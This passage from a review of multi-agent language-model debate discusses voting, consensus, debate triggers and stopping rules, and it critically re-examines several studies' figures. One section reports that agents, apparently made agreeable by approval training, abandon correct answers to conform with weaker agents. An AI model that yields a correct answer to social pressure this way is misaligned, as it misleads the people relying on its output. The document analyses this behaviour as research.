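They conclude that adding agents generally helps. The trend is weak, since a score from 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points and neither column rises steadily. It is also little evidence for debate, because on MATH a vote over five independent answers from the same Llama model scored 56.8%, about the same as debates among five or six agents. The larger groups probably did better because they had more votes.

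Additional rounds helped even less. Accuracy fluctuated or stayed flat in both tests, and on MATH it fell slightly after the first rounds. Li and colleagues suggest that if agents cannot reliably recognize a right answer, further discussion changes their opinions without making them more accurate.

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) varied the number of agents and the number of rounds before the vote, each from one to ten. The agents were copies of Llama 3 8B with different expert personas, and they answered questions from StrategyQA, which require several steps of reasoning about everyday facts. Accuracy drifted slightly upward with more agents and slightly downward with more rounds, apart from an abrupt rise at the tenth round that Kaesberg and colleagues could not clearly explain.

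The evidence on rounds is more consistent than it first appears. Du and colleagues found improvement up to four rounds on arithmetic, where agents can easily check each other's working. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, most groups had become all right or all wrong within two rounds, leaving little to discuss. On most other tasks, any benefit from debate seems to come in the first exchange.

### How agents lose right answers

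Teams often have the right answer at the start of a debate but lose it by the end. Wynn and colleagues compared the majority vote before and after two rounds of debate for ten teams of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

| Teams | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six teams with at least one GPT-4o-mini | −1.6 | −0.2 | +1.1 |
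| Four teams without GPT-4o-mini | −6.0 | −8.3 | −0.9 |

Debate lowered accuracy for all ten teams on CommonSenseQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. It lowered accuracy for seven of the ten on MMLU and four on GSM8K. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, since each test used 100 questions and five repetitions, but some are large. On MMLU, the accuracy of a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%.

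In almost every team, more agents changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The team's vote can still become more accurate, because one agent's change affects the result only if it changes the majority answer. Wynn and colleagues also report that stronger agents gave up right answers after reading weaker agents' answers more often than weaker agents learned from stronger ones.

One question is how much more likely a die is to show a number above 3 than to show two even numbers in a row. GPT-4o-mini first gave the correct answer of 25 percentage points, the difference between 50% and 25%. After receiving answers from a Llama and a Mistral agent, it counted only two of the six faces as even on the second roll. This lowered the chance of two even numbers to about 17%, and the model changed its answer to 33. Nothing in the other agents' answers could justify the change, because a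 die still has three even faces after the first roll.

Wynn and colleagues suspect that training on human approval makes models agreeable, so they adopt another agent's answer as they would a user's opinion. The results fit this explanation but do not test it. A model could also change a right answer because it was unsure, and the weaker models, which should be unsure more often, did lose more accuracy.

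Li and colleagues classified 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65 to agents reinforcing one another's false assumptions. In another 17, the right answer came up during the debate, but the rule for choosing the final answer did not select it. Those 65 cases do not show that debate did harm, because even without discussion the same agents might have outvoted the right answer or never produced it.

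Kaesberg and colleagues tested whether agents could catch a mistake after a debate by giving them the final answer and asking whether to keep or replace it. Agents challenged 75% of the wrong answers that the experimenters had planted. But on StrategyQA, an agent that saw the preceding discussion was 60% less likely to challenge the result than one that saw only the answer. The replacements did not improve the answers, and on the two reasoning tasks they made them worse in about 3% of cases.

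Li and colleagues tested a possible remedy for agents agreeing too readily, in which one agent has to oppose the other as a devil's advocate. The original form of this method uses a judge to decide the outcome, so it is closer to judged debate. The method scored below a single answer for all five text models, and weak models lost the most. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 38.2% with it, compared with 51.1% for a single answer. Qwen2.5 7B dropped from 78.4% to 40.6% on MATH, while the 14B version barely changed. When the answer is right, the opposing agent has to invent an objection, and a weak model is apparently less able to recognize that the objection is wrong.

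### Model strength and team design

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) varied several features of a debate one at a time, using logic puzzles about knights, knaves and spies. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. The agents first assign a role to every character. They then discuss the characters one by one, and may revise a role after each discussion. Finally, the team votes on each character separately, and a stronger model breaks ties.

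Their debates produced far larger gains than those in any of the studies above. The share of puzzles that the team solved completely rose from 17% to 69% with four characters, from 6% to 47% with six, and from 3% to 36% with eight.

The study's design inflates these gains. Voting on each character separately can combine parts of different solutions into one that contradicts itself. On puzzles with four characters, the first vote was right only 17% of the time, while the average agent was right 35% of the time, so the vote was a poor baseline. The average agent still improved from 35% to 77%, but each agent had also worked through the puzzle again, character by character. Wu and colleagues did not run a comparison in which one model took the same steps without reading other agents' reasoning, so the structured second attempt may explain much of the improvement.

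Comparisons between Wu and colleagues' debates are more informative because they all followed this procedure. The researchers used regression to estimate how each feature related to the final share of correctly identified roles.

| Feature | Estimated change in final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Initial accuracy 10 points higher | +6.0 points |
| One more agent | +6.6 points |
| No clear majority at the start | +8.5 points |
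| One more character in the puzzle | −3.0 points |
| A second pass through all the characters | +1.9 points (not significant) |
| Agents see each other's confidence | +2.3 points (not significant) |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' ability matters more than the structure of the debate. The fourth agent they added was always the strongest, so their estimate for team size, which seems to contradict this conclusion, mixes the effect of size with that of ability. A second pass had no clear effect, even on puzzles where an early mistake affects everything that follows.

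Stronger models also corrected themselves more often when the majority was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in as few as 3.6%. When the majority was right, its members ended up with the right role more than 97% of the time.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that an agent always starts in the majority, and that the majority is right 70% of the time. If the agent keeps 97% of its right answers, its accuracy after the discussion is

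0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × (share of wrong answers it corrects).

An agent that corrects 34.4% of its wrong answers ends at 78% accuracy, a gain of 8 points. One that corrects 3.6% ends at 69%, slightly worse than it began. The same debate can therefore help a strong model but not a weak one. This also explains why initial disagreement is useful, since there is no wrong majority to overturn.

### Designs that may make later rounds useful

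The martingale argument assumes that agents are equally able, that they learn nothing from one another's reasoning, and that the final answer depends only on the last round. Researchers have tried to change each of these conditions.

Some debates mix different models, which may know different things. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) paired seven small open models in all 21 combinations. Each pair had to decide whether a character's behavior in a short story fit the social norms of a given country. Both models answered, gave each other feedback once and answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, decided.

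Llama 3 and the 9B version of Gemma 2 scored 63.7% and 68.9% alone. After the exchange in this single round of debate, they scored 66.5% and 76.7%. The larger model then settled any disagreements, which raised accuracy to 79.7%. Gemma 2 therefore improved by debating a model that was weaker overall, which should rarely happen between copies of one model.

But the larger model scored 79.2% alone, so anyone who could run it had little reason to hold the debate. Some of the improvement also comes from extra thinking. When Ki and colleagues had each model criticize its own answer instead of debating, Gemma 2 rose to 72.5% and Llama 3 to 65.7%. Debate improved both models more than self-criticism did in only 9 of the 21 pairs.

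Mixing models does not always help. In Li and colleagues' tests, mixed teams averaged 72.9% on three text datasets, the same as the best team of identical agents. The worst team of identical agents averaged 63.6%, so a mixture can still be useful to someone who does not know which model is best. Adding a much weaker model can lower accuracy. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, three Llama agents scored 57.8% on MMLU after debating, but two Llama agents and a Mistral scored 43.6%.

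Training the agents for debate is another approach. In *MADA-RL*, three "generators" answer a mathematics problem, and three critics read those answers and write their own in the next round. During training, a critic's score for an answer is

2 × (correct − *g*) + a small adjustment for length,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *g* is the share of generators that were right. Leaving length aside, a critic that finds the right answer when every generator failed scores 2, and one that fails as well scores 0. If every generator was right, a critic that agrees scores 0 and one that changes the answer scores −2.

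The formula changes how the critic learns without making hard problems more valuable, since a right answer scores 2 more than a wrong one on both hard and easy problems. Training mostly reinforces successful corrections on hard problems and mostly discourages needless changes on easy ones. The untrained agents in Wynn and colleagues' debates lacked both habits.

After training for debate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 41.9% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, up from 39.9%. The trained critics also improved on the generators' answers more often than any other model tested, which suggests that the second round contributed to the gain. Two other versions of the same base model scored higher, at 43.1% and 44.3%, after training on much more data without debate.

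A further option is to keep credit for answers from earlier rounds. Cherian, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, divide the agents into solvers, which answer questions about images, and reflectors, which grade each answer 0 (wrong), 1 (unsure) or 2 (right) and explain why. Another model summarizes the criticism and sends it back to the solvers. After *k* rounds, the system adds up the grades each answer received, with the grade from round ℓ multiplied by

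ℓ / (*k*(*k* + 1)).

In a three-round debate, the multipliers are 1/12, 2/12 and 3/12. Later answers therefore count for more, but a late switch cannot easily outweigh an answer that the reflector has approved twice. Suppose a solver gives answer A in the first two rounds, and the reflector grades it 2 each time. In round three, the solver switches to B, which gets a 1. Answer A scores 2 × 1/12 + 2 × 2/12 = 0.50 and B scores 1 × 3/12 = 0.25, so A wins. A vote based on the last round would have chosen B.

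Before adding up the grades, the system compares the solvers' and reflectors' responses across many problems to estimate how often each agent makes mistakes, and gives less weight to those that make more. This doesn't require known answers, but it assumes that the agents make mistakes independently. If several models share a misconception, the method may treat their agreement as a sign of reliability.

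Cherian and colleagues report gains of 2–7% over earlier debate systems and other ways of combining answers. Their system changes the mixture of models, the agents' roles and the scoring together, so the gain cannot be credited to extra rounds alone. The scoring rule does reduce the risk of adding rounds, because a bad final round no longer decides the result.

### What takes the judge's place

Without a judge, a decision rule determines the final answer. Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven rules while keeping the models and prompts the same. Under a consensus rule, the agents talk until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them accept one answer, depending on the rule. Under a voting rule, they talk for three rounds and then choose among the proposed answers. The table gives the average for each type of rule with three Llama 3 8B agents.

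| Task | One answer with reasoning | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reasoning) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test scored by how closely an answer matches the reference answer. Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. They suggest that consensus makes several agents check the same fact, while voting lets them follow different lines of reasoning.

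The division is less clear than the averages suggest. Voting's 13.2-point advantage on reasoning tasks comes almost entirely from MuSR and SQuAD 2.0, and on StrategyQA it is only 0.2 points. MuSR consists of long mystery stories, and its murder mysteries normally have two suspects, so a guess would be right about half the time. Scores below 30% may therefore reflect answers that failed to name a suspect properly rather than poor reasoning. If so, voting may have helped mainly by forcing a choice. On SQuAD 2.0, consensus did worse than voting on questions that the text answers but better on those it does not answer. The differences on knowledge tasks are smaller, and only the one on MMLU-Pro clearly exceeds the variation between runs.

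Debates also differed in length, averaging 1.42 rounds under consensus and 3.38 under voting, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the decision rule. Agents usually reached consensus almost at once. On MuSR, consensus scored about the same as a single answer, as one would expect if the other agents simply approved the first proposal.

A voting rule can fail when agents agree too readily. Under approval voting, each agent may support as many answers as it likes, and agents often supported all of them. This produced ties, and 59% of these debates never reached a decision.

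Speaking order affects accuracy for the same reason. In Kaesberg and colleagues' default format, one agent proposes an answer and the others respond in turn, mostly by refining it. Having every agent draft its own answer before reading the others' raised accuracy on StrategyQA by an average of 3.3 points. A stricter format, in which agents saw only the solutions from the previous round and could not discuss them, raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Sharing reasoning without solutions lowered it by 6.4 points.

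These results suggest that the first speaker has undue influence, which fits the finding in *When Order Matters* that a strong model had more influence when it spoke first. Letting the best model open the debate is therefore an advantage if it is known which model is best. Otherwise, simultaneous first drafts are safer, because the agents then see independent answers alongside any wrong one. Wu and colleagues instead varied the order in which agents discussed a puzzle's characters, and found no significant effect.

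### Differences between subjects

Li and colleagues conclude that debate helps more with reasoning than with factual recall. Their data only partly support this, and the result depends on the choice of baseline. The table shows the gains from debate in percentage points, averaged across the five text models.

| Subject | Dataset | Over one answer with reasoning | Over a vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
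| General knowledge | MMLU | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| General knowledge, harder | MMLU-Pro | +4.2 | +2.1 |
| Mathematics | MATH | +3.1 | −0.3 |
| Mathematics | GSM-Hard | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Medicine | MedMCQA | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Medicine | MedQA | +2.9 | +2.3 |
| Science | GPQA | +0.5 | −2.2 |

On MATH, debate was clearly more accurate than a single answer, but voting did just as well. Voting suits mathematics because wrong calculations tend to produce many different numbers, while correct ones agree. The benchmarks where debate beat voting were MMLU-Pro and MedQA, which combine knowledge with reasoning, so a simple split between knowledge tasks and reasoning tasks does not describe the results.

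On GPQA, the five models were right only about a third of the time, and the vote beat debate for all of them. The theorem of Hu and colleagues implies that debate should improve the average agent even here, but the final answers after debate were hardly better than a single answer. This result is closer to the martingale prediction, or to a mild majority effect, because the vote at the end of the debate should itself have raised accuracy.

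Results on MMLU can depend heavily on a study's setup. Li and colleagues found that debate among Llama 3.1 8B agents raised accuracy by 3.0 points over a single answer and 1.2 points over a vote. Wynn and colleagues used the same model and essentially the same procedure, but the accuracy of their three-Llama team fell by 3.8 points. Their Llama alone was also far less accurate, at 55.6% compared with 71.6% in the other study. Wynn and colleagues had asked for a bullet-point summary of the reasoning, which may have lowered accuracy, and the two studies used different samples. The difference between the two studies' results is larger than most of the differences between subjects within either study.

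On questions about images, debate beat voting by about 4 points averaged over five models and six datasets, but half of that gain comes from PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images. Asking for step-by-step reasoning badly hurt most models on PathVQA. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 39.6% when it answered directly and 14.4% when it reasoned first. The vote used reasoned answers, so it started from a much lower accuracy than it needed to, and a single direct answer beat debate by 10 points.

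Without PathVQA, the average gain over voting is 2.5 points. The gain is larger on two sets of visual reasoning problems, at 3.5 and 3.8 points, but absent on MathVision, a set of competition mathematics problems with pictures. Li and colleagues also tested a method that gives each agent its own way of reasoning. For all five models, it did worse than ordinary debate on text but better on images. They suggest that an image contains more for different agents to notice, whereas a short text problem gives them all the same facts.

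## Methods that decide when to debate and when to stop

Debating every question wastes money when the first answer is already right, and can change some of those answers to wrong ones. Researchers have therefore built triggers that select which questions to debate and stopping rules that end a debate once more rounds would change little.

### What a debate costs

In judge-free debate, *n* agents answer once and then again in each of *T* rounds. Suppose that each answer is *L* tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and that every agent reads all *n* answers from the previous round, including its own. Leaving aside the question itself:

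- Model calls = *n*(*T* + 1)
- Tokens written = *n*(*T* + 1)*L*
- Tokens read = *n*²*TL*
- Tokens read if agents receive the whole transcript each time = *n*²*L* × *T*(*T* + 1)/2

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) gives the same growth, *Tn*², for the number of messages that agents read from one another.

Three agents that debate for two rounds after their first answers, with 300 tokens per answer, make nine calls, write 2,700 tokens and read 5,400. Nine independent samples take the same number of calls and written tokens, but no agent reads the others' answers. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, the debate costs as much as 12.6 independent answers. In the GSM8K test by Huang and colleagues, even a vote over nine independent answers was more accurate than a nine-answer debate.

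Agents in long debates read far more tokens if they reread the whole transcript each round. Over ten rounds, the same three agents would read 148,500 tokens this way, compared with 27,000 if they saw only the latest answers.

### Triggering a debate after self-criticism

Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, use a single model's first response to decide whether to hold a debate:

1. The model answers with step-by-step reasoning, argues for a plausible alternative, and then gives a final answer with a confidence score for each side.
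2. Software extracts 41 features from the question and the response. They include the confidence scores, the number of hedges such as "maybe", the number of contrasts such as "however", and the complexity of the sentences.
3. A small neural network turns the features into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.7 or higher, the system keeps the answer.
4. If the score is lower, one debater defends the answer and another challenges it for up to five rounds. A judge built on the same model ends the debate when one side is clearly better.

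Fan and colleagues trained the network on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, and GQA, a set of questions about images. The labels recorded only whether the first answer was right. Labels that recorded whether a debate had fixed the answer worked poorly, because debate did so in only 6–9% of cases and a debate over the same response could succeed in one run and fail in the next. The network therefore estimates how doubtful an answer is, and doesn't calculate whether a debate would help enough to justify the extra computation.

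The earlier formula for corrected and spoiled answers shows where the threshold ought to lie. A debate that corrects a share *c* of wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of right ones raises expected accuracy when *p*, the first answer's chance of being right, satisfies

*p* < *c* / (*c* + *s*).

On GSM8K, debate corrected 67% of wrong first answers and spoiled 20% of right ones, so it should help when *p*, the probability that the first answer is right, is below about 77%. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the threshold is about 86%. Setting a lower threshold saves tokens but skips some debates that would have helped. This calculation assumes the correction rate *c* and the spoiling rate *s* are the same for all questions, which is unlikely.

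The table shows the results with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The numbers in brackets are the average tokens read and written per question. The last column compares iMAD with debating every question. The last three datasets contain questions about images.

| Dataset | One answer | Debate on every question | iMAD | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6% (653) | 81.9% (4,034) | 82.0% (1,300) | 68% |
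| MMLU | 86.8% (764) | 89.5% (3,348) | 89.2% (1,010) | 70% |
| GSM8K | 71.3% (618) | 76.4% (3,446) | 84.8% (1,025) | 70% |
| OKVQA | 88.3% (1,945) | 89.8% (7,803) | 90.3% (2,601) | 67% |
| VQA-v2 | 77.5% (2,245) | 81.0% (8,796) | 81.3% (3,489) | 60% |
| ScienceQA | 86.0% (1,720) | 89.4% (6,777) | 90.8% (2,893) | 57% |

Fan and colleagues also advertise a saving of 92%, but that is in comparison with a more expensive five-agent method on MedQA.

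iMAD can beat full debate because it avoids many harmful debates. On GSM8K, debating everything corrected 19.1% of all answers and spoiled 14.0%. iMAD debated only 22% of the questions, but this was enough to correct 16.2% of all answers, and it spoiled just 2.7%.

iMAD's 13.5-point gain over a single answer on GSM8K is probably unusually large. Gemini's starting accuracy of 71.3% was below the 76.7% that Huang and colleagues measured for the much older GPT-3.5, so the setup may have caused errors that were easy to fix. When Fan and colleagues repeated the test, iMAD gained 6.1 points over a single answer with GPT-5 nano and 3.4 points with Qwen 3.0. Its gains over full debate were less than 1 point.

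Some of the token counts are also hard to believe. A trigger cannot raise accuracy by more percentage points than the share of questions it sends to debate. With Qwen 3.0 on MedQA, a full debate used an average of 178,063 tokens, and iMAD used 521 more tokens per question than a single answer. The extra tokens would be enough for an average debate on only 0.3% of questions, yet accuracy rose by 3.5 points. Either the chosen debates were far shorter than average, which would be odd for doubtful questions, or something other than debate improved the answers.

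### Triggering a debate when confidence is low

A simpler trigger uses the model's confidence alone. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in its response and keeps the answer if the average is above a threshold. Otherwise, two more agents answer, and each of the three revises its answer after reading the other two responses and their confidence scores. A vote or a judge then decides the final answer.

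The next table gives the results of the voting version. The numbers in brackets are the average calls per question with the trigger, compared with six for every full debate.

| Model | MuSR: one answer | MuSR: full debate | MuSR: trigger | StrategyQA: one answer | StrategyQA: full debate | StrategyQA: trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0% | 44.6% | 45.5% (1.50) | 70.7% | 70.1% | 71.2% (2.53) |
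| Ministral 8B | 51.1% | 48.5% | 53.7% (1.48) | 67.7% | 70.7% | 68.1% (3.16) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.8% | 57.3% | 57.1% (1.80) | 78.2% | 79.0% | 80.8% (1.92) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.3% | 57.3% | 57.8% (1.02) | 80.4% | 80.4% | 82.5% (1.07) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.8% | 58.7% | 59.4% (1.28) | 78.4% | 79.9% | 77.7% (2.64) |

The trigger matched or beat full debate in seven of the ten comparisons. It did worst with Qwen2.5 72B on StrategyQA, where it was less accurate than a single answer.

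The same check on the share of debated questions casts doubt on the Llama 3.3 70B results. Each debate adds five calls to the first, so an average of 1.02 calls means about 3 of the 756 MuSR questions went to debate. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points, or 11 questions, so at least eight of those improvements must have come from something other than debate, such as a difference in the prompt.

Both teams' comparisons with voting are also unreliable. Both teams normally set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to zero. If they also did so for the vote, the repeated answers would have been nearly identical, so voting could not have helped much. This would explain why a vote over five answers gained only 0.7 points on MedQA.

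*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) provides better evidence for confidence triggers. In this study, models classified the relations between parts of an argument. Debating every case improved 249 predictions and worsened 236. Debate helped when the first model's confidence margin was small. At margins above 0.8, it changed 49 predictions, 62% of them for the worse. Limiting debate to the least certain 14% of cases therefore kept most of the benefit and avoided much of the harm.

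### New subjects and confident mistakes

A confidence threshold that works on one subject may fail on another. Eo and colleagues chose theirs from 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 by comparing accuracy and the share of debates skipped, which requires known answers. Fan and colleagues tested Eo's method with the threshold fixed at 0.8 on all six of their datasets. Its accuracy averaged 82.3%, compared with 81.1% for one answer, 84.7% for full debate and 86.4% for iMAD. Fan and colleagues developed iMAD as a rival method, but their comparison shows what a user without labeled answers might expect.

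iMAD's network transferred better, since it learned from biomedical and image questions and still worked on arithmetic. However, Fan and colleagues had to retrain it for each new base model, using new labeled responses. They also warn that it stays fixed after training, so it may become unreliable when the model or the subject changes. Their prompts ask the model to choose from listed options, so the results don't show whether the trigger would work for programs or essays.

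Confident mistakes are a problem for both methods. Fan and colleagues found that wrong answers often received high confidence scores, sometimes higher than right answers did. Averaging over tokens makes this worse, because most tokens affect only the wording. Suppose the model gives 99 tokens of a 100-token response a probability of 0.95, and gives the one that decides the answer a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.9455, high enough to skip the debate at any of the three thresholds.

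Self-criticism exposes some of these mistakes but misses many. iMAD skipped debate for about 65% of the wrong first answers on MedQA and about 79% on VQA-v2. On MMLU, it caught only half of the mistakes that a debate would have fixed. Fan and colleagues explain that wrong answers to short factual questions often sound fluent and contain few signs of doubt.

A skipped debate counts as a good decision if the debate would not have fixed the answer. This is reasonable when the only alternative is a debate between copies of the same model. But if the answer is wrong, the user gets it with no warning, even though a different model or a search might have corrected it. A high score from the trigger that decides whether to debate is therefore a reason to skip the debate, but only weak evidence that the answer is right.

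### A stopping rule based on the spread of right answers

Hu and colleagues, whose theorem supports debate, also developed a rule for when to stop a debate. After each round, they count how many of their seven agents answer each benchmark question correctly and look at how these counts are distributed.

If every agent had a 50% chance of being right on every question, all seven would be right only 0.8% of the time. In practice, some questions are easy for all of them and others mislead them all. The Beta-Binomial distribution allows for this by letting the chance of a right answer vary from question to question. The probability that *s* of *k* agents are right is then

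BB(*s*; *k*, α, β) = C(*k*, *s*) × B(*s* + α, *k* − *s* + β) / B(α, β),

where C(*k*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* agents from *k*, B is the beta function, and α and β set how the chance varies. With α = β = 1, every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and all seven agents are right 12.5% of the time.

Hu and colleagues combine two such distributions, with weights *w* and 1 − *w*, because the counts form two peaks, one near zero and one near seven. They estimate the weight and the four shape parameters anew after each round. From these they derive *F*ₜ(*x*), the estimated share of questions on which an agent's chance of being right is at most *x*. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between this curve and the one from the previous round:

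*D*ₜ = max over *x* of |*F*ₜ(*x*) − *F*ₜ₋₁(*x*)|.

If the largest difference is at *x* = 0.5, where the curve fell from 40% to 37%, then *D*ₜ is 0.03. The debate stops when *D*ₜ has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

Across 22 combinations of model and dataset, debates stopped after two to eight rounds, most often after five or six. Stopping early lowered accuracy by an average of 0.3 percentage points, and by at most 1.03, compared with running ten rounds.

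The rule looks efficient by these figures, but the comparison is with a ten-round debate, which uses a lot of compute. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, including those for a debate that always lasts three rounds.

| Dataset | Vote, no debate | Three rounds | Stopping rule (rounds) | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench | 81.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% (4) | 82.3% |
| JudgeBench | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.7% (6) | 68.1% |
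| LLMBar | 77.8% | 81.3% | 81.3% (5) | 81.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 72.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% (5) | 74.3% |
| MLLM-Judge | 68.0% | 68.2% | 68.6% (5) | 69.3% |
| JudgeAnything | 83.5% | 85.1% | 85.7% (8) | 85.7% |

Hu and colleagues report that their rule used an average of 5.5 rounds, compared with three in the fixed debate, yet they write that it used fewer. It scored 0.3 points higher, a difference much smaller than the margin of error on any of the datasets. If agents read only the latest answers, they would read about 83% more text under the rule than in the three-round debate.

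The rule also needs known answers, because it counts how many agents are right, so it can't stop a debate on a question whose answer isn't known. A developer could run it on a labeled sample to choose a number of rounds for similar questions, but comparing the accuracy after each round would serve the same purpose.

Other stopping rules work without an answer key. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), a judge model scores how closely the agents agree after each round, and a statistical test on the scores decides when to stop. The paper presents this only as a way to save compute. *HCP-MAD* (2026) pairs two different models and stops when they agree. If each model keeps switching to the other's previous answer, the system ends the exchange and passes the question to a further stage.

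It is doubtful whether adaptive rules are worth using. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) compared them with a fixed cutoff at round three in debates where each agent reads only a few others. The fixed cutoff had the highest average accuracy and used the fewest tokens. The adaptive rules did better on some tasks but used more tokens. Accuracy was already near its peak in rounds two to five.

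### Whether stable agreement means a right answer

In Hu and colleagues' experiments on JudgeBench, the Gemini groups were right about 68% of the time when the rule stopped them. Most groups were unanimous by then, so roughly a third of their stable agreements were probably wrong. These errors appear in the two-peaked distribution as the peak near zero, which consists of questions that nearly every agent gets wrong.

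Once agents agree, more rounds do little to correct their errors. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), agents debated whether documents were relevant to a search. Researchers continued 651 debates to round five after the agents had agreed in round one. In round two, 96% of the agreements remained. About 5% of the agreements were wrong after the first round, and the share was still 5.1% after the fifth. Among the cases that remained unclear after two rounds, further debate tended to lead agents to agree wrongly that the document was irrelevant.

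Agreement between agents is also more reliable in some subjects than in others. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), when debates stopped as soon as all agents agreed, they lasted an average of 1.4 to 1.8 rounds. The accuracy of those early agreements ranged from 67.9% to 94.9% across subjects. The paper proposes keeping a set of plausible answers, built to contain the right one at a chosen rate such as 95%, and accepting an answer only when no others remain in the set.
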